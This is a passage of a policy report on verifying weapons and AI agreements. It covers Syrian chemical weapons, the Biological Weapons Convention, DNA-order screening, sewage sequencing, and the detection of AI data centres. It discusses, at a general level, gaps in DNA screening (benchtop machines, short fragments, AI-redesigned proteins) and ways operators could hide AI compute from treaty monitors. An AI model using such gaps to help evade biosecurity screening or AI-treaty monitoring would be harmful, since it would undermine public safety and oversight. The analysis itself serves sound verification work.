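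Governments outside Syria knew all this but disagreed about what to do. Russia rejected the findings against its ally Syria and used its UN Security Council veto to end an international inquiry into who was responsible for the attacks. No country asked for a challenge inspection. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did not give inspectors access to any more sites.

Inspectors' access changed when the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that inspectors had known of 26 locations linked to the programme, and that information gathered since the fall points to more than 100 others. They had visited over 20 sites since March 2025. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.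 Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta, and some of the bombs were the type dropped on Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah.

According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed the organisation's assessment since 2014 that Assad's government had withheld information. Russia's delegate at the Security Council complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly. The OPCW's case does not depend on Syria's new leaders, who have a motive to blame the old ones, because the organisation had doubted the declaration for more than ten years before they took power.

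The new government added 42 of the bombs to Syria's declaration and destroyed them, and the OPCW verified this in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such destruction since 2014. Sabrina Dallafior, who now heads the OPCW, said in November that a team had just found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, said his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

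Even when a government cooperates with inspectors, its chemical weapons may never be fully accounted for. According to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes have complicated the search. Inspectors also had to leave the country in March 2026 because of the danger. Military Times quotes the Middle East analyst Randa Slim, who is concerned that former officials may know where other weapons are and could sell them.

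### The Biological Weapons Convention and Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons entirely but has no inspectors. Its members have agreed to submit annual reports on laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, though many don't. A small office in Geneva handles the paperwork, but nobody checks the reports that arrive.

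A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received US support. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed investigation.

The Soviet Union helped set up the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it on a huge scale. The best evidence available to outsiders at the time came from an accident. In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of around a million, began dying of anthrax. Lewis and colleagues put the number of deaths at about 68. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

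Local doctors had reason to doubt this, because many victims had the lung form of the disease, which people get by breathing in spores. The security police took hospital records, but two pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. Reports reached the West through emigrants, and US intelligence already suspected a military compound in the city. In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation.

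It could do little more than ask, because no inspector had the right to investigate on site. Some Western scientists found the meat story plausible for years, since anthrax does infect livestock in that region. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then visited the city and worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the compound, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Contaminated meat would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. Meselson's team published a map of the cases in 1994 and estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

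The map was highly specific evidence, but the team needed addresses, workplaces and a cooperative government to draw it, and it did not have these until 13 years later. By then, defectors had described the wider programme. British and American experts had also visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991 and seen equipment that did not fit their hosts' peaceful explanations. The British and American governments raised the matter privately, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader.

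### Iraq's plant at Al Hakam

In 1988, Iraq built its main biological weapons plant at Al Hakam, southwest of Baghdad, and used it to grow anthrax bacteria and make botulinum toxin. Allied commanders did not bomb it during the 1991 Gulf War because they did not know what it was. Foreign companies had sold Iraq equipment and supplies for its programme, but each order could have been for a hospital or a civilian laboratory.

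After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Its inspectors first visited Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made animal feed, in 1991. They thought it strange that an animal feed plant was isolated and heavily guarded, with widely spaced buildings. But these features did not prove that the plant made weapons, and Iraq kept to its story for nearly four years.

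Purchase records exposed Iraq's biological weapons program. Using information from other governments and from suppliers, UNSCOM established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, mostly in 1988. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so this was almost 200 years' supply. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological agents, and in August, after a senior official defected, that it had put them into weapons. UNSCOM destroyed the plant in 1996.

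This case shows that biological weapons production, like chemical weapons production, can be traced through its materials. The starting cultures were tiny, but a state that wanted thousands of litres of agent needed tonnes of nutrients to grow them, and those left a record. A group that needed only a few kilograms of agent would not have stood out in the same way.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

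In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and some vaccine plants, among other sites. A new organisation would have made random visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

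On 25 July 2001 the United States announced that it could not accept the text, even with changes. The talks needed consensus, so they stopped. Other countries also had objections, but only the United States rejected the whole approach. Several, including Iran and China, wanted to limit the export controls that Western countries apply to biological equipment, and Western countries refused.

The United States argued that inspections designed for missiles or chemical weapons do not suit biological weapons. In its view, a violator could work at a small undeclared site, and inspectors at a declared site would see only equipment that is legal everywhere. A clean report would create false confidence, and visits could expose the secrets of drug companies and US biodefence work.

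Around 1999, a Pentagon agency built a small plant in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market and grew harmless bacteria there to learn what signs a bioweapons plant gives off. According to press accounts, the purchases raised no alarm. This shows that suppliers can miss a small plant, but it was a single staged test by people who weren't afraid of arrest, so it doesn't show how often suppliers would miss one.

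European governments, which supported the protocol, replied that verification can be useful without being certain. A government that wanted to cheat would have to write a false declaration, keep it consistent every year and persuade expert visitors that it was true. Any mistake could justify a closer investigation. The 1991 visits to Soviet institutes and the discovery of Iraq's nutrient imports show that experts on site can find such mistakes.

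The example of Iraq favours the supporters' case, however. UNSCOM could go almost anywhere without permission, in a defeated country under sanctions, and it still took four years. The protocol's visitors would have had far weaker powers. They might have made it harder for a state to run a large programme behind a civilian front, as both Iraq and the Soviet Union did. They would probably have done nothing about a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which no government would have known to declare.

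### The working group in 2026

Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and made only modest progress in February 2026.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, covers the August session. By the end of the session, delegates had formally or informally agreed to 93.5% of the draft. But every agreement is provisional until all members accept the whole text, and the hardest questions are in the part not yet agreed. On the first day, some delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks.

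Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. The United States has questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification measures, and India wants any verification arrangement to apply equally to all members. Delegations have now agreed on almost all the wording about what future verification talks might cover. An older dispute over trade restrictions may be harder to settle, because importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and exporting countries want to keep the final decision.

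The group's last five working days are 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, told delegates he was optimistic but warned that the whole process could collapse if they did not agree. A review conference in 2027 would then consider the report. If delegates accept the draft, it will create another working group to discuss verification, but inspectors will still have no right to enter a laboratory.

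## Screening DNA orders and sequencing samples for new outbreaks

Sensors and treaty inspectors cannot be relied on to find a biological weapons laboratory, so researchers and governments have looked for evidence in DNA orders and in samples from infected people. An attacker may have to order DNA from a company, which could prevent the attack by screening the order and refusing it. After a release, the first people infected shed the pathogen's genetic material, which laboratories can find by sequencing sewage or nasal swabs, though this can only make the response start sooner.

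### How a supplier checks an order

DNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, called nucleotides, whose sequence carries an organism's genetic instructions. DNA and its close relative RNA are nucleic acids. Synthesis companies make DNA with whatever sequence a customer sends, so most biologists no longer need to copy it from a living organism.

Concern about the trade in synthetic DNA goes back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2009 leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic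 Acid Sequencing*.

A supplier screens both the order and the customer. Gammack describes the procedure from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

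Matches almost never happen by chance, because a stretch of 50 nucleotides has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences, far more than any database holds. False alarms happen because harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous relatives, and because vaccine researchers order genes from real pathogens for good reasons. An order is therefore strong evidence of what a customer wants to make, but much weaker evidence of why.

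Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software catches 95% of malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The supplier would have to review about 1,000 flagged orders, each with about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. If customer checks cleared 99% of the harmless ones, about ten flagged orders would remain.

A DNA supplier can check a suspicious order much more easily than an intelligence agency can check a list of suspicious buildings. The supplier can ask the customer for an explanation and hold the order while it waits. A false alarm takes up staff time and delays someone's research, but it doesn't require a search in a foreign country.

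### How many suppliers screen

Screening began as a voluntary practice, and Gammack calls it largely an "honor system". It costs money, slows some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win the sale. ISO 20688-2, an international standard for making synthetic genes, includes screening, but no company has to adopt the standard unless a government or customer requires it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends that US rules follow ISO standards. She also expects that if the United States required screening for sales there, many foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep their American customers.

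The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and it wants to keep would-be attackers from knowing which suppliers are lax.

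Secrecy is needed because a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from them without being flagged. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being flagged. Coverage of 80% is therefore a fairly strong deterrent to buyers who don't know which suppliers screen, but a weak one to those who do. It also matters whether the 80% counts companies or orders, since a few large suppliers could handle most of the world's orders while many small ones didn't screen.

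### The rules in late 2026

The United States has the most detailed rules. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, part of the US health department. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

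NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the new policy works. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to do four things:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
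- verify its customers' identities
- report flagged orders
- keep its records for at least eight years

NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and stage mock attacks on suppliers and their software, so regulators will no longer rely only on companies' own assurances. Testers can submit as many fake orders as they need to estimate how often a supplier catches one, but the estimate covers only the evasion methods they think of.

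A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only private customers can continue without screening. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, and NIST can carry out its duties only if it gets the money.

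Congress could extend the duty to everyone. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and cover every seller, reseller and maker of synthesis machines, whoever the buyer is. Support is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter in favour, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Responsible manufacturers also have a commercial reason to sign, because a universal rule would impose the same costs on their competitors.

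Britain relies on guidance, the UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which addresses everyone who makes or uses synthetic DNA in the country. A minister confirmed in February that the guidance is voluntary, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). The government has surveyed how many organisations follow it. In July, ministers planned to decide within 12 months whether to make it legally binding, according to the UK government's progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

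A European Union proposal would go further than either. The European Commission argued that national screening rules within the EU differ or don't exist, and it included common rules in a draft European Biotech Act. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines. As a regulation, the act would apply directly in every member state, but it needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers. In June 2026 the ministers agreed a negotiating position on a companion directive about modified microbes and organs, but the screening rules are in the regulation (ESWI, *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*).

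### What screening can miss

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the sequence. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. However, the policy applies to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about the many already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full time on securing benchtop machines, even though their 2030 goal depends on securing them.

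The 50-nucleotide threshold is another weak point. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that the policy leaves shorter pieces unscreened. Monrad and colleagues consider it insufficient to screen only gene-length orders now that assembly techniques have improved, and they support screening shorter fragments. That would probably produce more false alarms, since a short fragment is more likely to occur in harmless organisms too. Orders dispersed among several suppliers are also harder to detect, because each supplier sees only its own. Reporting flagged orders to a central authority, as the US policy requires, could help connect them.

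Screening also compares DNA with sequences scientists already know to be dangerous, so it may miss a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble any of them. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that some proteins redesigned by AI could escape existing screening software in computer tests, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be harmful.

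Someone who already has a pathogen doesn't need to order its DNA. Aum Shinrikyo and Iraq both began with existing bacteria, so even perfect screening would not have exposed either programme. Gronvall similarly points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Only someone who can't get the organism any other way has to rely on synthetic DNA, which is probably more common with an extinct or tightly controlled virus than with a bacterium that lives in soil. Sentinel Bio has started a second programme to look at other points in the supply chain, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

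### Reading everything in a sample

If nobody stops a release, the next task is to detect the outbreak quickly. Public-health agencies have tested sewage for viruses since the 1960s, when they used this method to track polio, according to *Comparative Analysis of Viral Communities in Hospital, University and Urban Wastewater*. Sewage contains faeces, urine and respiratory secretions from everyone connected to the sewer, including people who feel well and have not seen a doctor.

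Most sewage tests are targeted, meaning they detect a known stretch of a known organism's genetic material. They are cheap and sensitive, but they miss any organism they weren't designed to detect. Untargeted sequencing, also called metagenomics, reads random fragments of all the genetic material in the sample. Computers then sort these fragments, called reads, by organism, and analysts can search old data for a virus that was unknown when the data were collected.

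The difficulty is that nearly all the reads come from harmless gut bacteria and other microbes. The expected number from the pathogen is

Matching reads = N × a

where N is the total number of reads and a is the pathogen's relative abundance, its share of all the genetic material in the sample.

Kohle, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens*, tested the sensitivity of this method directly. They flushed 10 trillion harmless bacteria down a toilet in a district of 36,000 people, sampled the sewage arriving at the treatment plant for seven hours, and repeated the experiment a week later. They could then compare what they found in the sewage with the known amount they had flushed, which is impossible in a natural outbreak.

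Their release shows how quickly even a large amount becomes diluted. If each resident uses 200 litres of water a day, about 2.1 million litres would flow past in seven hours, carrying about 5 million of the released bacteria per litre. A litre of raw sewage might hold 100 billion bacteria in all. The released strain would then make up one in 20,000, and a laboratory that took 20 million reads should get about 1,000 from it. (The water use, total bacteria and number of reads are assumptions, and the sum ignores differences in genome size.)

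A virus early in an outbreak is much rarer. To predict how rare, researchers need to know how its relative abundance depends on the share of people infected. Simon Grimm and colleagues modelled this relationship by pairing sequencing data from past sewage samples with public-health estimates of how many people had each virus at the time. The relationship varies between viruses because some reach sewage in much greater amounts than others.

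The table below uses round numbers to show the effect. It assumes that one read in ten million comes from the virus when 1% of people are infected, and that this share falls in proportion to the number infected. It also assumes that the laboratory takes a billion reads and that analysts want at least five matching reads before they believe the result.

| Share of people infected | Expected matching reads | Chance of at least five |
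|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 97% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 56% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.4% |

The last column is calculated as if reads arrived independently. Real samples vary more, especially when only a few people are infected and any of them may be away from home on the day of sampling.

Detecting a virus that is a tenth as common in sewage takes only ten times as many sequencing reads, provided that almost nothing else in the sewage shares its sequence. Sequencing costs rise with the number of reads, so detecting an outbreak a tenth of the size costs up to ten times as much per sample. By comparison, the heat sensors described earlier need a hundred times as long to detect a source with a tenth of the power.

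Analysts have no reference sequence to match a truly new pathogen against. They can instead look for reads that partly resemble a known family of viruses, any sequence whose share of the reads keeps growing from week to week, or known sequences joined in ways that do not occur in nature. Each method produces more false alarms than searching for a known virus, so analysts would want more reads before acting.

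### What earlier detection gains

Suppose infections double every three days. Ten times as much sequencing allows detection when a tenth as many people are infected, which is 3.3 doublings, or about ten days, earlier. Laboratory delays quickly cancel this gain. If a city has 1,000 infections when workers take the sample and the result arrives six days later, the city has about 4,000 by then. Eliminating that delay would speed up detection as much as quadrupling the sequencing.

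Speed is one reason to sequence samples from hospital patients as well. The UK government reports that 18 hospital sites are setting up untargeted sequencing for patients with severe respiratory illness, which takes an average of seven hours to produce a diagnosis, compared with two to three days for standard tests. A patient's sample also contains far more of the pathogen than sewage does. But the patient has to become seriously ill and reach a participating hospital first, and by then an infection with a long incubation period could have spread widely.

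### Swabs, airports and air sensors

Nasal swabs fall between sewage and hospital samples. Collectors ask volunteers in a public place to swab their noses, and a laboratory pools the swabs and sequences them together. A respiratory virus makes up a much larger share of the genetic material in an infected person's nose than in a city's sewage, so the laboratory needs fewer reads. The weakness is that at least one infected person has to take part. If a share p of people are infected, the chance that n random volunteers include at least one of them is

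1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 300 volunteers has a 95% chance of including at least one infected person when 1% of people are infected, but only a 26% chance when 0.1% are. Raising that to 95% would take about 3,000 volunteers. More sequencing reads can't detect an infection if no infected person was sampled, whereas sewage includes nearly everyone connected to the sewer. Volunteers are also unlikely to be a random sample, since people with symptoms may stay at home.

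Airport programmes apply the same methods to travellers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has collected swabs from arriving passengers who volunteer, and waste from aircraft toilets. Sampling at a few airports can reveal outbreaks in many countries, including those that do little testing. It is less useful for detecting a release in the airport's own city, because the first people infected may not be travelling by air.

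The US BioWatch programme was designed to detect germs released into the air over a city. It began after the 2001 anthrax letters, which infected 22 people and killed five. Samplers draw outdoor air through filters, which workers collect for laboratories to test for a short list of agents. Unlike sewage sequencing, this can reveal a release before anyone falls ill. Early warning matters a great deal for anthrax, which rarely spreads between people, because antibiotics work best before symptoms appear.

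However, the sensors have to be in the right place and test for the right agent. They would probably have missed the anthrax letters, which people opened indoors. BioWatch has also picked up bacteria that occur naturally in the environment, so a positive result doesn't prove an attack. Sequencing sewage doesn't require guessing where a release will happen or what it will contain, but it works only after people have been infected.

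### Networks in 2026

A new national system in Britain collects sewage from 31 sites, but it tests for 12 priority pathogens, so it would not detect an unlisted one. Untargeted sequencing is further along in hospitals. Eight large hospital sites send data to a national platform, which has processed more than 6,000 samples. Last winter it found microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples. That is encouraging for diagnosis, but the patients were already ill, so it is weak evidence of how early the platform would detect a rare new virus.

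In the United States, a large group of universities, public-health laboratories and sewage utilities has tried the untargeted method on sewage from around the country. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes this work. Some laboratories combine the two approaches by first capturing genetic material from a long list of known viruses and then sequencing what they capture. Child, Airey and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of targeted sequencing with untargeted sequencing in *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*. Capture raises the relative abundance of the listed viruses, so fewer reads are needed, but it misses some unlisted ones.

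None of these networks detects preparation. A group could spend years growing and testing an organism in a closed laboratory without leaving a trace in the city's sewage, unless the organism escaped. Even when sequencing finds an outbreak, it may not show whether someone caused it on purpose. In the past year, British agencies held their first computer-based exercise in looking for signs of genetic engineering in sequence data. A natural strain would carry no such signs, so if an attacker released one, investigators would need the kinds of evidence that solved the Sverdlovsk case: where the victims had been, the wind direction, and testimony from someone willing to talk.

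## AI data centres and training runs seen from outside

AI developers train their largest models at some of the most conspicuous industrial sites in the world. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, puts New Carlisle in Indiana first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, and a gaseous diffusion plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would draw about 1.4 megawatts.

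The largest AI training runs are therefore visible from outside, and they are becoming easier to see. Epoch AI's research index, *AI data centers*, reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A modest run is harder to spot because it can fit in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. How much a treaty could rely on outside observation depends on how small a site must be for satellites to miss it, and on what its owner could still train there.

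### How analysts estimate a site's power

Cooling equipment is the main outward clue to an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a rack about two metres tall, filled with AI chips, uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans alone can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it away from the chips and large cooling units release it outdoors.

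According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, all close to one building. They count the cooling units, count and measure the fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units)/overhead

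IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit's figure for water flow through the towers implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

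Permits can also help check power supplies. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs a permit for them, and the application often lists their number and size. At Abilene, estimates from six sources of different kinds ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Based on product specifications, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its results have fallen between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites. Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of those estimates, however, so this range probably overstates the model's accuracy. The institute says that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a giant site from a medium one, but the true order of the top three sites could be different.

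Some errors are larger, as when the model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because analysts had mistaken air-cooled units for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Even a perfect power estimate would leave the computing capacity uncertain, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and New Carlisle has 818,000, although Colossus 2 has less power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Dividing power by capacity gives about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2, 1.3 at New Carlisle and 2.1 at Horinger. An observer who didn't know which chips a site used could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

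### Watching a known site and finding an unknown one

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a public map of 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026, the institute estimated that the map covered 46% of global capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%).

Most of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's map is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more that opened in 2024 or later. It often learns about a site from an announcement, a news report or a database before looking for it in satellite images. The map is good evidence that analysts can measure known sites, but weaker evidence that they could find a site whose owner had not disclosed it.

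The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) draws the same distinction after examining two sites. One was a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, which the company Khazna announced in October 2024. An image from May 2024 shows little more than two fenced yards and some storage units, which could precede almost any kind of building. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still appeared incomplete in August, although the company may have meant something else by its statement.

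The other was the original Colossus site in Memphis, run by xAI. By April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. Local people complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines. The federation also inferred from images that a third substation would supply about 150 megawatts, because it was about the same size as one whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility later announced a roughly similar figure.

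The federation concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are better for following construction than for finding data centres from scratch or monitoring their operation. A finished site changes little from month to month, and cars outside show only that staff are probably there. Construction can give warning long before a site opens, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, though xAI reportedly built Colossus in 122 days.

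Thermal images could help show whether a finished site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips inside run constantly. The company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 metres in March 2026. The federation thinks this is probably sharp enough to show heat from parts of a data centre, but leaves testing it to future research. A cold-storage warehouse also runs day and night, so a steady temperature alone would not identify a data centre.

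### Where detection breaks down

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) asks how small a secret AI facility must be to become too hard to find. It divides the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: controlling chips in monitored facilities, making sure new chips go to such facilities, and finding existing chips outside them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first as facilities shrink, because the other two tasks depend much less on facility size.

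Their case rests largely on cooling equipment. The table gives their figures for three sizes of facility, using US commercial buildings as the background.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling | How common it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Cooling towers serve 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², but 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use them |
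| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar units serve 43% of buildings |

The smallest of these facilities would fit in a 12-metre shipping container, and the largest in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of tall cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. To be a useful sign, the towers need to be large as well as out of place, because the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and even 3% of them is well over 100,000.

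Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. The test measured only how often the program detected real data centres, and a search of a whole country would also need a very low false-alarm rate.

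Other methods have similar limits. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but they need access to the airspace and still see only the outside of the building. Electricity records can reveal a nearly constant load, but many factories have one too, and the utility has to cooperate. Vibration sensors might detect underground machinery, but they have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching.

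An operator could stay out of electricity records by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes hiding from the grid relatively easy at any scale. But the generators may make the site easier to see from above, as xAI's turbines did at Colossus.

Sales records put an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are listed under China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

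This limit is loose, because a million H100s would have nearly as much computing capacity as Colossus 2. Ownership records also don't show where a chip is, so a government could hide chips that they correctly assign to one of its own companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities below 10,000 H100-equivalents are much harder to detect, even if nobody hides them. With deliberate concealment, monitors can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure depends on a single open analysis, that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that their estimates for deliberate concealment are very uncertain. They also leave out consumer graphics cards and any legal or commercial obstacles to monitoring.

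### Hiding 100,000 chips

The seabed is one proposed hiding place for a large data centre. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and sit in 75 to 100 steel pods about 35 metres down.

Their calculation shows how a strong source can become a weak signal. If a current of speed v carries the heat away through a layer of water w metres wide and d metres deep, the water warms by

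ΔT = P/(c·v·w·d)

where P is the heat released each second and c, about 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree, is the heat that seawater can hold. With 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres and a depth of 10 metres, a current of only 0.17 metres per second limits the warming to 0.3°C. The sea surface naturally varies by about that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, the warming could be between about 0.7°C and 2.4°C, so an operator would avoid still water.

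Sound travels further. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor could detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres from shore, so the sensor would probably have to be inside them. It would also pick up similar hums from ships, wind farms and pumping stations, so the sound alone wouldn't identify a cluster.

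Building and repairing the cluster would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables such a site would need. Repairs would be frequent. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one roughly every half hour. Spare equipment could handle some faults but would be very expensive.

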